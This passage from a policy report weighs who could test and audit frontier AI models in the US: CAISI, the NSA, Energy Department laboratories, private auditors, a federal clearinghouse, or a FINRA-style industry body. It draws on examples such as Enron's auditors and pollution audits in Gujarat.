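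Burns would have supervised tests of his former employers' models, which was a respectable reason to hesitate over him. But governments usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer, and the department did not publicly give this as its reason. The episode is good evidence that the administration can remove a director almost at once without a full explanation, though not that anyone has altered a test result. If CAISI found that Anthropic's safeguards were the best in the industry while the president was quarrelling with Anthropic, the next director would have to consider how the administration might respond if the finding were published.

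In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president is more likely to fund an office he controls.

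Congress could try to protect CAISI by making it a separate agency, an option in the study the House Science Committee proposed. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh doubt that separation would now achieve much. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss FTC members.

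A legal duty to publish test results would protect CAISI's work better than moving it elsewhere in the government. If the law required CAISI to release an unclassified summary within 60 days of each test, a president could still replace the director, but could not hide a result without CAISI visibly missing a deadline.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA is qualified mainly because it breaks into computer networks and defends the government's own. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, its director is the "National Manager" for national security systems, the networks that carry the country's military and intelligence secrets. Few other organisations can judge from experience whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended target.

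The NSA also knows what foreign hackers can already do. Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finds a way to break into a common type of router. A civilian tester would probably report an alarming new skill, while an NSA tester might recognise a method that a foreign spy service has used for years.

Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test and lets testers use real flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Publishing a benchmark built from such flaws would give attackers a list of targets. The case for keeping the detailed tasks classified is therefore strong for hacking tests.

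The case for keeping everything else classified is much weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the June order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Each of those systems has some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts or outside experts can examine. Officials could publish the number of models tested, the kinds of skill measured and how long each review took without revealing any of the tasks.

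The NSA also has its own interests in the test results. According to Mitchell, Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which makes it a customer as well as a tester. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it sometimes benefits when a software flaw goes unrepaired. In 2017, criminals spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, using a hacking technique that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA. If Kestrel found a similar flaw during a test, the agency's defensive staff would want the software's maker to know, while their colleagues might prefer to keep it secret. The order's clearinghouse for distributing fixes should encourage disclosure, but people outside government could not easily check whether the agency had disclosed a flaw.

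### One director, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the NSA director both help set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote its proposal, argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the relevant skills is in a position to catch an error.

Her description is slightly too strong, because the Treasury and CISA also help write the benchmark and the director must consult other officials before deciding. But none of those officials can overrule the director. If the benchmark has a fault, such as a task that a model can pass by guessing, the agency that helped write it will also interpret the score.

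Liu would bring in outside assessors. The Defense Department would choose qualified federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards for frontier models. These are research organisations that work for government under long-term agreements but that universities, non-profits or companies run. Twelve federal agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, partly because the centres can recruit scientists and give independent advice. Liu names four candidates:

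- the MITRE National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they would judge. Liu accepts that another step would add time and expense but considers both manageable.

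But independence from companies meets only half of her criticism. The four centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on her list. An assessor sponsored by the agency under review would find it awkward to report that the agency had made a mistake. Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute or a centre sponsored by another department would be a better choice for reviewing the NSA.

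Liu's model for the last step is FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud computing services before federal agencies use them. An assessor examines a service against security requirements published by NIST and writes a report, which a federal official uses to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. AI testing should likewise separate the people who establish the facts from the official who decides what to do about them, so that there is a record of bad findings even if the official ignores them. FedRAMP's requirements are also public, so a company can point to the rule that an assessor misread. A developer that fails a classified benchmark can't do that, so outside assessors with security clearances would be more useful for AI than for cloud computing.

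### Who gets early access

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA.

Early access is valuable, so choosing who gets it can distort a market. Suppose two banks of similar size compete in the same cities and only one gets Kestrel on 1 May. That bank has three more weeks to find its own weaknesses, and it can tell customers about its early access. With published criteria, the other bank could at least show that it meets them and ask why officials left it out.

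If function alone decides who gets early access, a water company may qualify and still have nobody who can repair the flaws a model finds. In comments published by CNAS (2026), a defence policy think tank, Vivek Chilukuri observed that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the security practices of a decade ago. Officials might do better to give early access to the firms that maintain such utilities' software.

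### The Energy Department's laboratories

Hawley and Blumenthal would give the testing to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The laboratories have almost no substitute on nuclear questions, because the law confines most of the relevant knowledge to them and a few other places. They also own some of the world's fastest computers and employ biologists and chemists. Ten of the department's laboratories already help CAISI through its taskforce.

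Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the department's nuclear security agency had built a filter that distinguished dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The government could describe dangerous questions without giving the company the answers. But both sides wanted this filter, so the project resembles CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent more than a review that might delay a product.

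Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, which gives their scientists some independence from the White House. The department's leaders are less independent of the AI industry. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department is building AI systems for science with private companies. It may be slow to publish bad test results for a model if it needs the developer's help with this flagship project.

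The Atomic Energy Commission, from which the Energy Department partly descends, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said that promotion was weakening regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Putting AI testing in the Energy Department would create a milder form of the same conflict, unless the testers had their own budget and reported separately.

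The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also need to know whether an AI system works well enough to use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that under a Trump memorandum they will build their own means of testing and make proof of reliability a contract term. But testing whether a system obeys its commander may reveal nothing about whether the public version helps criminals.

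### What an audit checks

The other two candidates are private. An auditor mostly checks whether a company's claims about itself are true, although people debating these options often treat an audit and a capability test as the same thing.

Suppose Kestrel's developer promises that no employee can copy the model's weights without two approvals. An auditor asks for the log of every copy made that year, picks 60 entries at random, and checks each for both approvals. If all 60 have both, the 3/n rule from earlier puts the highest plausible rate of unapproved copying at about 5%. The auditor would also ask whether anyone could copy the weights without creating a log entry, because the sample would miss those copies.

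The auditor could do all this without prompting Kestrel. The company could pass the audit with a model that can shut down a power grid, as long as the company's controls work as it says they do, and could fail with a harmless model if they don't. A capability test can show that Kestrel is able to attack the grid, but not who has access to it.

Some audits go further and judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, as the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers. Proposals for such audits range from a short check of one system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

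With AI agents, it matters more whether testers check only the result or also the process. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers using older methods would only check whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read every step the agent took could miss a serious mistake.

Private auditing is gaining supporters. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) covers the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of frontier models. It also reports that under the European Union's code of practice, developers whose models may pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing. Some readers think the European rules imply a need for independent auditors.

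Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked in the same Associated Press article what role government testing plays if companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. A reasonable answer is that the government should run the tests that require secret information, and auditors should check companies' conduct throughout the year.

### Who pays and who chooses

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An auditor who wants the contract renewed therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency.

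The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the best-known warning about auditors paid by the companies they audit. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it, together well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI audit firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its revenue from each, so by that measure it would have far more to lose from an honest report than Andersen had.

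Congress responded in 2002 but still let companies pay for their own audits. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of advice to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Financial auditing shows that auditors need oversight too. Under the Accord, a board committee receives the auditor's report, but the Accord does not create an inspector of AI audit firms.

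Garcia and Siegel Singh would go further and stop developers from choosing their auditors. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, they call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, use fees from participating companies to finance audits, and assign an auditor to each company. A strict auditor of Kestrel would have less reason to fear losing next year's work, since the developer could not take its business elsewhere.

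The plan's weak point is that the fees would be voluntary. A company that disliked its auditor's report could leave, and if a large developer left, the clearinghouse would lose much of its income. Compulsory fees would solve this but would need a tougher law. A federal clearinghouse would also answer to political appointees, so political pressure could replace pressure from developers.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes how testing could be run outside government. An independent non-profit would manage a pooled fund and take advice from industry and civil society. It would publish a list of approved methods and the criteria for assessors, including a record of red-teaming and good internal security. An independent manager would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

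The best evidence on whether such changes matter comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories there. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

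That is encouraging for the clearinghouse, but the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from repeating the measurements. Also, a second inspector can check a chimney reading by repeating it, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. The result therefore applies best to audits that check facts, such as the approvals in Kestrel's log.

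### Clearances, capacity and state law

Private auditors can't see the NSA's classified benchmark, or the weapons secrets that some tests depend on, unless their staff hold security clearances. The government does clear employees of private contractors, so the obstacle is time and money. A small firm may wait many months before its new hires can start.

Skilled people are also scarce. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from an older report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number ready to do the work. The Accord will make the shortage worse, since its six signatories all need external auditors at once. Many qualified people will have learned the work at one of those six, so they will have the same conflict that Burns faced.

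Even an accredited auditor, paid well from an independent fund, would still have difficulty assessing AI models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and her co-authors, warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

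Some states are not waiting for the field to mature. Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of frontier developers, a subject on which the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would displace state rules. Two California bills take different routes:

- AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law calls for, and the public could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. The bill would not itself make a developer undergo an audit.
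- SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get some legal protection if someone later sued over an injury.

SB 813's reward could attract developers that would ignore a purely voluntary scheme. It would also give them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to watch for certifiers that compete by lowering their standards. AB 1405 would help little on its own but would make any audit requirement safer, because a state that requires audits without regulating auditors may create a market for lenient auditors. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls.

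### A FINRA for AI

The administration has considered giving part of the job to the industry. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* that officials were weighing an independent regulator that would vet models' safety with industry input. Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body appeared the same month. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

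The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and it writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break them. The industry gets rules from people who understand its business, and the government avoids most of the expense.

But FINRA has powers that a group of companies could not give itself. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join by law, so a firm can't escape a fine by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A body that the Accord's signatories set up without a statute would have neither mandatory membership nor federal oversight. It might write useful standards, but a company such as OpenAI could leave if it was fined.

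FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and few of them could seriously damage it by leaving. An AI version might have six or ten, and the two or three largest would probably provide most of the money and experts. Those firms might then write rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet, which is the "moat" Ferguson warned about.

Supporters think careful design could deal with this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator, and that early design choices will decide whether it works. Others distrust government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The treatment of Burns supports his worry,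 but it doesn't show that companies would supervise one another any better.

Graham Steele draws the opposite conclusion from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but says that they cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's structure supports him, since a federal agency oversees it. Clayton seems to want something similar. He said in October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He would have to explain which agency would supervise an industry body, because one with no public supervisor would not fit that description.

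### Which arrangements fit together

Several of the candidates can share the work. The NSA could test models for hacking ability, the Energy Department's laboratories could test them for nuclear knowledge, and CAISI could run every test that doesn't require classified information. CAISI would also be the developer's single point of contact. The specialists should all work at one secure site to avoid making extra copies of the model weights. Research centres could check the NSA's scoring, but officials would still make the final decision.

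Private audits also work well alongside government tests. An auditor inside Kestrel's developer could confirm that the version CAISI tested in April was the one that went on sale in May, which CAISI can't easily do itself. A federal clearinghouse could assign the auditors, and an industry body could write the technical standards they use, as long as a public agency approved them.

Other choices cannot be combined. A developer cannot choose its own auditor if a neutral body assigns one for the same audit. CAISI cannot offer the public an independent view of White House policy if it takes direction from the White House on what to publish.

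If Congress wants test results to affect release, it also has to decide who makes the final decision. Gottheimer's bill would in most cases give that power to the NSA, while Hassabis's plan would eventually give it to an industry-funded body. If approval from either one were enough, developers would go to the more lenient one. If both had to approve, developers would have to wait in two queues and might face contradictory demands.
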